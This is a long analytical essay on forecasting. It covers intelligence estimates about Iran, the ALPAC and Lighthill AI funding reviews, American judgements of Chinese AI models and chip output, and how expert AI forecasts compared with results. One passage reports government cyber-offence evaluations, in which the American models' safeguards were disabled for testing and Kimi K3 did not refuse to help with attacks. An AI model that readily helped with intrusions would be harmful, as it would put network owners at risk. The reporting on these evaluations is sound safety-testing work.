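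The reliability of an intelligence estimate also depends on the type of question. The 2007 estimate concerned Iran's secret intentions, about which the agencies often know little. The council's 2026 judgement relied more on how Iranian institutions had worked for decades, which outside scholars could assess. Suzanne Maloney, an Iran specialist at the Brookings Institution, called the judgement "deeply informed". Counting missiles poses a different problem, because satellites can show repaired tunnels but not everything inside them. Trump had good reason to doubt whether Iran had kept exactly 70% of its missiles, but not to conclude that it had almost none.

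O'Neill's complaint is strongest about preparations for the war, which the analysts' warnings should have changed whatever Trump decided about starting it. Hegseth said of a closure of the strait, "We planned for it." Yet Trump said Iran's attacks on Gulf states had surprised him. RUSI argues that a government expecting those attacks would probably have sent more air defences to the region before the war. A leader who thinks a warning is only 20% likely to be right may still want the extra defences. In Israel in 1973, the prime minister did not hear how many analysts disagreed with the official estimate. If the accounts of Gabbard's warnings are accurate, Trump did hear the contrary view, so another office to argue for it would not have been enough.

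O'Neill wants Congress to receive a record whenever a president uses force. It would show what the agencies had expected, how confident they were, who dissented and what assumptions the president's plan relied on. It would also let critics check whether the agencies were as accurate as their leaks suggest, and make changes in a president's aims easier to see. In November, Trump said he had never been particularly interested in regime change, according to Republic World's *Reopening Strait of Hormuz Not Difficult*.

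## Two government reviews that cut AI funding, 1966 and 1973

When a government funds research into a technology, its pessimistic forecasts about that technology can be self-fulfilling. In 1966 an American committee saw no prospect of useful machine translation, and in 1973 a British mathematician reported that the central part of AI research was failing. Funding fell after both reviews, and progress was slow for years. But researchers elsewhere who kept their funding ran into many of the same obstacles, so the cuts explain only part of the delay.

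### ALPAC's comparison of people and machines

By 1964 the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about ten years, mainly hoping to read Russian science. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The other members included linguists, a psychologist and an AI researcher. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it. The committee also heard from people still working in the field.

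ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) judged machine translation mainly by whether it would soon save money or improve translation services. The Air Force already ran a system in which human editors corrected the computer's output. ALPAC compared this system with outside contractors and with the Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that used part-time translators.

| Service | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Time taken |
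|---|---|---|
| Air Force computer with human editors | $36 | 109 days on average |
| Outside contractors | $33 | About 75 days for a typical document |
| Joint Publications Research Service | About $22 | 15 days for 50 pages |

The agency charged $16 per 1,000 English words, which the table converts using ALPAC's own rate of 1.35 English words per Russian word. ALPAC seems to have skipped this conversion when it wrote that the agency could do the Air Force's work for less than half the price. But the computer's $36 left out overhead and equipment costs, so ALPAC was still right that the agency was much cheaper.

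The machine translations were also harder to read. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of Russian physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When humans had edited the machine translations, readers were still 11% slower and their comprehension was 13% lower.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, meaning translation without human editing. It thought sudden success very unlikely but did not rule it out. Victor Yngve, who led research on machine translation at MIT, agreed that the existing systems were probably uneconomical. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would come one day, but said nobody knew how soon researchers would learn enough to build it.

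Hutchins thinks one of ALPAC's comparisons was unfair. The committee printed recent machine translations of an article on space biology beside sentences from a 1954 demonstration, and pointed out that the older ones were easier to read. The 1954 program handled only a small set of chosen sentences, while the newer systems, some of them still experimental, had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them.

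### Funding after ALPAC

ALPAC still recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, without requiring it to produce practical translations. It also wanted better tools for human translators. In a German experiment, translators with ordinary dictionaries took 66% longer on average than translators with a computer-made glossary for their text.

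Before publication, the academy's reviewers feared that the report might end support for computational linguistics as well as translation. They asked Pierce to say how much money the field needed, and he suggested $2.5 million to $3 million a year, which was more than the government had been spending. ALPAC put the total for machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years, and Hutchins thinks American translation research received only $12 million to $13 million of it.

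ALPAC's negative message had more effect than its recommendations. Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years, and that researchers learned to keep quiet about their interest in it. But part of the decline came before the report. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown University's received no funding after 1963. Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still working on machine translation. Nor did ALPAC stop the work at once, since Wayne State University continued until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

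### Lighthill's case against general AI

In the early 1970s AI researchers in Edinburgh were pressing Britain's Science Research Council to buy an expensive American computer. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent view of the whole field. The council was worried about costs, according to a Royal Society blog post (2025). *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. It also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems.

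Lighthill spent two months on the survey. The council published it with comments from four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print or assemble products. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots", was supposed to connect the other two, and included programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. He thought A and C had made respectable progress but B had largely failed.

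Lighthill's main technical argument was about the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. Suppose a program has 10 options at each step. Looking 5 steps ahead means checking 100,000 sequences, and 10 steps ahead means 10 billion. At a million sequences a second, 5 steps take a tenth of a second, 10 take almost three hours and 20 take about three million years. A computer 1,000 times faster could search only 3 steps further in the same time.

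Programs could avoid this by using rules of thumb to ignore most of the possibilities, but Lighthill found that people had to write those rules using detailed knowledge of one subject. He reported a general view that systems able to learn for themselves across a large body of knowledge were unrealistic in the 20th century. He refused to base any decision on what might happen after 2000.

Lighthill cited ALPAC's verdict on translation as evidence and wrote that no later development had weakened it. The lack of such developments was weak evidence, because the United States funded much less of the relevant research after 1966. He also predicted that category B would lose prestige and then funding. That prediction could be self-fulfilling in Britain, because he was writing for the body that would decide the British funding, and he acknowledged that its decisions could strongly affect the field's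 future there.

### The replies and the cuts

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, replied that category B was basic research, and that the other two categories relied on the programming languages and ideas it had produced. Donald Michie, who had founded Britain's oldest AI group, in Edinburgh, said he wanted to use robots to test theories of intelligence, as engineers use wind tunnels to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers but had not asked for their views.

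John McCarthy of Stanford made a similar objection in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left no room for the field's main purpose, studying problem-solving itself, whether people or machines did it. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed their rules of thumb to reduce it. Lighthill had therefore not discovered a new problem, but McCarthy's reply does not show that anyone had solved it.

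Michie and McCarthy had an obvious interest in continued funding. Sutherland defended the field but thought British AI was weak, writing that much of the basic work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories. Michie disagreed but, as the founder of the Edinburgh group, left it to outside experts to answer. Sutherland wanted generous support for good researchers but advised against immediately spending a large sum, such as £1 million. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with Lighthill.

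In June 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill debating Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory at the Royal Institution in London. Lighthill argued that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. According to an introduction to an online edition of the Lighthill Report, the British academic establishment, including the council, lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

AI research continued in Edinburgh, though Michie lost influence there. In 1982 Lighthill told the council that his report had helped the Edinburgh work flourish. In a 1986 interview he said AI had developed "very much as I forecast". The fall in British funding was poor evidence that his forecast was right, because his report had helped cause it.

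### Where the research continued

The United States provides a better test of Lighthill's forecast, because cuts in Britain could not stop American researchers from proving him wrong. Michie estimated that the American AI effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one, yet the Americans did not build a general-purpose intelligence before 2000 either. The comparison is imperfect because the US military also became less willing to pay for open-ended AI research in the 1970s, but American laboratories still had far more money and better computers.

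Canada made English and French its official languages in 1969, and its government paid a group at the University of Montreal to work on machine translation. From 1977 the group's Météo system translated public weather bulletins, which used so few words and sentence patterns that the translations needed little editing. The group also tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals, but that project ended in 1981 because the system cost too much to develop and run. With steady funding, the group succeeded only in the narrower subject, much as Lighthill would have expected.

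Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, later developed a system called Systran. The US Air Force adopted it in 1970, four years after ALPAC criticised the Air Force's translation service, and the European Commission bought it in 1976. Many users needed only a rough idea of what a document contained, so they could use translations that ALPAC would have considered too poor. In the 1980s the Commission also spent heavily on Eurotra, a more ambitious system based on rules of grammar, but Eurotra never went into regular service.

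### Money, data or computing power

Around 1990 researchers at IBM used statistics instead of written rules to translate. They had a computer calculate which English and French words tended to correspond in Canadian parliamentary debates, which exist in both languages. The American mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested using statistics in 1949, but *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation* (Hutchins, 1995) explains that small computer memories and slow storage limited the first researchers. They also had little text that a computer could read, and in ALPAC's day keyboard operators usually had to type it in. From about 2016 neural networks, which learn from much larger collections of text, replaced the statistical systems in the main online services.

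The cuts after 1966 probably didn't delay faster computers much, because ALPAC found that language research had contributed very little to hardware. Steady funding might have produced trained researchers and digital text sooner, and someone might have tried statistical methods before IBM did. But most translation researchers were still writing rules when the field revived in the 1980s, so more money in the 1970s might only have paid for more rules. The lack of data and computing power therefore explains more of the delay than the lack of money.

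ALPAC made a clearer mistake about demand. It estimated that Americans spent only about $22 million a year on translation and could not see why anyone would mechanise such a small industry. It knew that one programme received five times as many requests for free translations as it could fill, but dismissed this, reasoning that people always want more of anything free. In 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering Systran's translations online for free, and hundreds of millions of people later came to use such services. ALPAC was right about what 1966 systems could do, but it judged their future economic value by a market in which every translation needed a paid translator. It also considered only the American government's needs, mostly for Russian, while Canada and the European Community had to publish in several languages.

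### Early promises and Japan's Fifth Generation

AI researchers had made a sceptical review more likely by promising too much. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Forecasts like these can attract money, but reviewers then judge the research against them and find that it falls short. In 1972 scientists were still writing to Lighthill that machines might match human intelligence in the 1980s and exceed it by 2000.

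Sutherland answered that failed predictions had no bearing on what researchers had achieved. That is true, but the failures gave the council a good reason to doubt new predictions from the same field. McCarthy admitted that some published forecasts had been mistaken and asked his colleagues to be more guarded. He had himself bet £250 on how well computers would play chess by 1978, and he lost. A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

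Fear of Japanese competition later restored some of the funding. In 1982 Japan's trade and industry ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which were supposed to reason logically, understand speech and translate languages. Japanese companies had recently caught up with American ones in memory chips, so the plan looked credible. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum warned in a popular book that the United States could lose its lead in computing. In 1983 the US Defense Department began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years. Britain began the £350 million Alvey Programme, which included AI.

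British advisers had become more favourable to AI too. Agar reports that Needham, who had mostly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a 1982 review that called for a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill had also pointed to Japan, but as a reason to fund practical work. He praised a £40 million Japanese programme to automate factory assembly.

The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992. Its engineers had built working computers with hundreds of processors, but ordinary machines had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised ones, and the project fell far short of its goals for language and reasoning. Western officials had judged it largely by its ambitions and budget, and researchers who wanted more funding had reason to emphasise the threat. Japan had published its plans, so secrecy does not explain this mistake, though it partly explains the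 one about the missile gap. Many Western experts also believed that rules and logic would lead to intelligent machines, so they overrated their own methods as well as Japan's project.

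## American judgements of Chinese AI and chips, 2018 to 2026

Western officials overrated Japan's Fifth Generation project. Some Americans think Washington now overrates China in the same way, while others think it keeps underrating China.

People who think China is well behind in AI usually cite chips first. Developers need huge numbers of advanced chips to train and run AI models, and since 2019 American export controls have limited what Chinese companies can buy. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argues that without the controls China would already have had stronger models.

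People who think China is close to the US in AI point first to its models. Chinese companies release good models a few months after American companies do, and often charge much less. In NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the technology executive Srinivas Padmanabhuni predicted, without giving a date, that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a country can have far fewer chips than its rival and still have models nearly as good.

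### A phone chip and DeepSeek R1

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of equipment for making advanced chips. In August 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone, and the analysis firm TechInsights took it apart and found that its main chip was made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. The chip belonged to the 7-nanometre generation, which the controls were supposed to stop China from making. In September Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told Congress she had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale".

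TechInsights had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, so the technology should not have been a surprise. Raimondo's claim was about production at scale, which taking one phone apart could not refute. But production at scale came within about two years. Patel and colleagues conservatively expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025. World Journal's *華為逆襲 今年AI晶片出貨將倍增* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report, puts China's advanced output in 2025 at about 30,000 wafers a month.

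Opinion on Chinese models changed faster. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who had chaired a federal commission on AI, said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead. That December he said China had caught up within six months. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* gives V3 a score of 94.1 on a combined set of tests, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out in May.

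DeepSeek's next model, R1, alarmed investors in January 2025. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed the race was "very competitive". Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, later calculated that R1 matched a score an American model had reached 130 days earlier. If that is right, Schmidt underestimated Chinese AI in May and then overestimated it in December.

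### The 200,000 Huawei chips

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's capacity to make its Ascend AI chips that year would be "at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, 2025). But he warned against "a false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025).

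Much higher figures were already public. A month earlier, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) had reported a Mizuho Securities analyst's estimate. The Wall Street Journal had reported planned deliveries of more than 800,000, which TrendForce (2025) cited alongside the government's figure.

| Estimate of Huawei's AI chips in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
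| The Wall Street Journal, spring 2025 | More than 800,000 |
| Mizuho Securities, May 2025 | 700,000 |
| Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 |
| Implied by The Wall Street Journal, July 2026 | About 750,000 |

The last figure comes from people who told the newspaper that Huawei would ship about 1.5 million chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. None of these numbers is an audited count. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025) quotes Bloomberg's sources, who implied a 2025 total of only about 300,000 for Huawei's main chip, the 910C, while Patel and colleagues estimated 653,000. But all of these numbers are well above 200,000.

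Kessler's figure is most defensible if he meant only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of the controls. Each 910C uses two dies. In August 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as what Huawei could manufacture "indigenously", but Kessler's reported statement doesn't include that word. Even for chips made entirely in China, the figure may be too low, because Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies for well over a million chips that year. In any case, Chinese companies can train models on Huawei's chips whether the dies were made in China or Taiwan.

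Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark", but then made a similar mistake. They expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly, to limit China's production of AI chips. China had stockpiled 13 million units, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of new controls and their enforcement. Once the stockpile ran out, they thought, China could make enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. Huawei reportedly expected to ship 1.5 million chips, at least five times as many. Their forecast assumed no smuggling, and Huawei may miss its target, but they had found a real shortage and overestimated how much it would hold China back, as American analysts had done with Soviet uranium.

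Counting chips also exaggerates China's strength. According to the World Journal article, Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's, so 800,000 Huawei chips would do the work of about 200,000 from Nvidia. The research firm Bernstein estimated that China's AI computing power in 2025 was 14% of America's. The Commerce Department was therefore right that China was far behind in computing power, although it was badly wrong about the number of chips.

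### Chinese lithography

China's chipmakers lack the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier, and it has never been allowed to sell them to China. In April 2025, its chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. In December, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate the light but had not made a working chip. The Chinese government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

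Seven months later, the analysts in the World Journal article still thought China needed at least ten years to match existing EUV machines, and the most pessimistic said 50. This forecast and the earlier one can both be right, because a machine that prints a few working chips in 2030 may still be years from running all day in a factory. As of October 2026, Chinese factories still relied on the previous generation of machines, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*.

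Chinese chipmakers have already achieved more with older DUV machines than the officials who designed the export controls assumed, by exposing each layer of a chip several times. The method is slow and wasteful, and Mizuho estimated that only about 30% of Huawei's 910C chips worked. Still, forecasters could correctly predict when China will have EUV machines and be wrong about when it will have enough AI chips.

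### The American government's own tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the US government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it could have a reason to conclude that China is behind. But the details of its tests make a simple bias less likely.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, so developers could not have trained a model on their answers.

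| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public | 46% | 79% |
| Moving software to a new language, not public | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |

A test on which both models score over 90% cannot show much of a gap between them. CAISI therefore combined its results to estimate an ability score for each model, the way examiners compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve roughly 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

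In July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, could break into computers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model scored 32.2% on writing attacks against flaws in a web browser, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did in 20 of 41 tasks.

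Kimi K3 may still be more dangerous than the American models in some hands. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks, and because it is an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download and run it. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

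### What "months behind" means

Estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro is range from two to eight months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates a lag of 2.2 months from an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Britain's institute puts V4 Pro and another Chinese model four to seven months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models since January 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla got 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models and has described its report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

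Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, which is a reason to trust the private results more.

The date chosen for the Chinese model matters almost as much. By Raschka's method, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a score that Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached on 1 September. The gap is 52 days if it is counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access, and 64 days if it is counted to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. It is 93 days if it is counted to 3 December, when the model was still the open-weight leader, although its score had not changed. A lag counted to the current date grows by a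 day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model.

It can also hide a change in the size of the lead. At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, only three points below the leader (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Four months can mean a large difference in capability when models improve quickly. Epoch's average gap in points was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight months.

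The gap between open and closed models is also not the same as the gap between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, much further behind than Kimi. Alibaba has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best American models, so comparisons of open-weight models leave it out. They also leave out whatever American companies have built but not released.

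The measures even disagree about the past. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025, while yaroslavvb finds that it was widest, at almost ten months, around the release of V3 a few weeks earlier. Credible charts can therefore be found to support either the claim that China is catching up or the claim that it is falling behind. None of these measures puts the best Chinese models years behind. The late-2026 evidence supports a gap of roughly two to eight months between public models, with the larger figures coming from tests that are harder to prepare for.

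Customers care about price as well as ability. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were Chinese. But closed models took 96% of the revenue there in mid-2025, so heavy use of Chinese models does not mean they earn much.

### Did belief in the controls lower the estimates?

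When the Commerce Department gave the 200,000 figure, it was estimating the results of its own policy, and a low number made the controls look effective. The department may have assumed that the controls were working, as American analysts in 1948 assumed that export controls were slowing the Soviet bomb. No public document shows that this assumption produced the figure, and Kessler's warning about complacency is evidence that it did not.

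The estimate then became a basis for further policy. The House committee wanted the government to decide which chips could be sold to China based on what China could make itself, so an estimate that was too low would make the limit too low. The committee sensibly wanted an annual intelligence assessment, so that the department that ran the controls would not make the judgement alone.

Supporters of the export controls can explain most Chinese successes without changing their view. Huawei's chips used Taiwanese silicon, and Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the output of American models, a practice called distillation. There is evidence for both explanations. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favors the controls, writes in *On Kimi K3* that distillation clearly explains part of the model's success but nowhere near all of it. A rival can also advance through leaks and copying, so forecasts of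 China's progress should include them.

The strongest reply is that the chip shortage was real and affected Chinese developers. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed training of DeepSeek's next model. When V4 finally appeared in April 2026, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #166* that "compute constraints bind" and had forced DeepSeek to focus on efficiency instead of matching the frontier. CAISI's eight-month gap fits that account. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the only problem with Chinese AI chips was that factories could not make enough, and that the shortage would last through 2028. He had a reason to blame chips instead of his own company, but customers were short of them too. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the price of Huawei's newest chip rose by about 20%.

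This is good evidence that more chips would have helped China, but weaker evidence of how much American controls held it back, because by 2026 Beijing was causing some of the shortage. Washington had licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* (2026) reported that deliveries had stalled over customs disputes and American conditions, while Chinese authorities steered companies towards domestic chips. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had made a forecast that was at least partly self-defeating. He had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology. According to the World Journal article, senior Chinese officials found this insulting, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying from Nvidia.

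### Who gains, and how the race took hold

Nvidia gains if Washington believes that China will soon make its own chips, because export controls would then seem only to cost American companies sales. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". Anthropic favours tighter controls, which would also slow its Chinese competitors. People who advocate controls can use almost any estimate of China's progress, since a low one suggests that the controls work and a high one suggests that they need strengthening. Sacks used both R1 and Kimi K3 to argue against regulating American AI companies.

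Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea of a race to 2017, when China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned by the Senate about Facebook's misuse of personal data, warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Defence contractors made similar arguments, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 Schmidt's commission called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. Several people who shaped the 2022 controls came from that commission and from research institutes concerned with advanced AI. Some believed the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage.

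According to The New Yorker, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in a 2025 submission to the White House, in support of proposals that included looser copyright rules for training data.

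These motives do not settle how close China is, because a convenient belief can still be true. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported some of the institutes behind the controls, so it has interests of its own. Its better argument is that Americans may be mirror-imaging when they assume Beijing is racing to build human-level AI. China's main AI plan does not mention human-level AI and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build human-level AI. Chinese chipmakers also plan to raise output of advanced chips more than fifteenfold by 2030, which would help China either build such AI or use AI more widely.

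Transformer also warns that the claim that America and China are in an AI race could be self-fulfilling, as earlier fears of a rival's weapons were. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant pointed out that America's new AI plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

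## How expert forecasts of AI progress compared with results

People who argue about China's progress in AI rarely attach a probability and a date to their claims. Organizers of forecasting tournaments and surveys ask for both, so anyone can check the answers later. Most AI forecasts from 2022 to 2025 that can now be checked underestimated progress, especially in mathematics. But the forecasts in one 2025 survey were nearly right, and a famous scenario published that year predicted faster progress than occurred.

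### Tournaments and surveys since 2022

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Others were superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions with known answers. Four were about how well AI would do on tests, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level on it in July 2025.

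| What happened | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

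All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But someone who saw a 10% chance of generally fast progress could have given each result about 10%, and a single fast period could then have produced all four.

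The same people expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, against forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000. Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that never happened. Combining people's forecasts made them much more accurate, but they still did not beat the trend rule.

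AI researchers' forecasts for mathematics were even less accurate. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median answer was that AI would need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. When the organisers asked more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, the median date was about 2054, as Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. An OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date. The 2024 median was also about four years later than the 2023 one.

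The researchers' forecasts for broader milestones were unstable too. In the 2022 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In the 2023 survey, fourteen months later and with mostly identical questions, that date moved to 2047. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, also found that individual answers varied widely.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported the first answers from LEAP, a standing panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, so some of them were much closer than the median.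 According to AIgazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, 23% of the experts expected AI to solve FrontierMath by 2030. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or fixed test, of several hundred extremely hard math problems. The best score on it reached 94% in September 2026.

The panel answered again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* found that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over nine months. Even so, assuming AI will beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Solving one famous problem does not prove those forecasts wrong, because they concern a much broader ability.

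Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and later compared his own and other people's forecasts with the results. He had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists did, but models reached 40% a year early. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks that take a person three hours, the evaluation group METR's measure of task length, with 80% reliability. It did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together earn at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but their combined rate passed $100 billion in July.

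Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of his examples come from mathematics, programming and revenue. Most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and he agrees they were right.

### A survey that was nearly right and a scenario that was too fast

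In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

| Measure | When people forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
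| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
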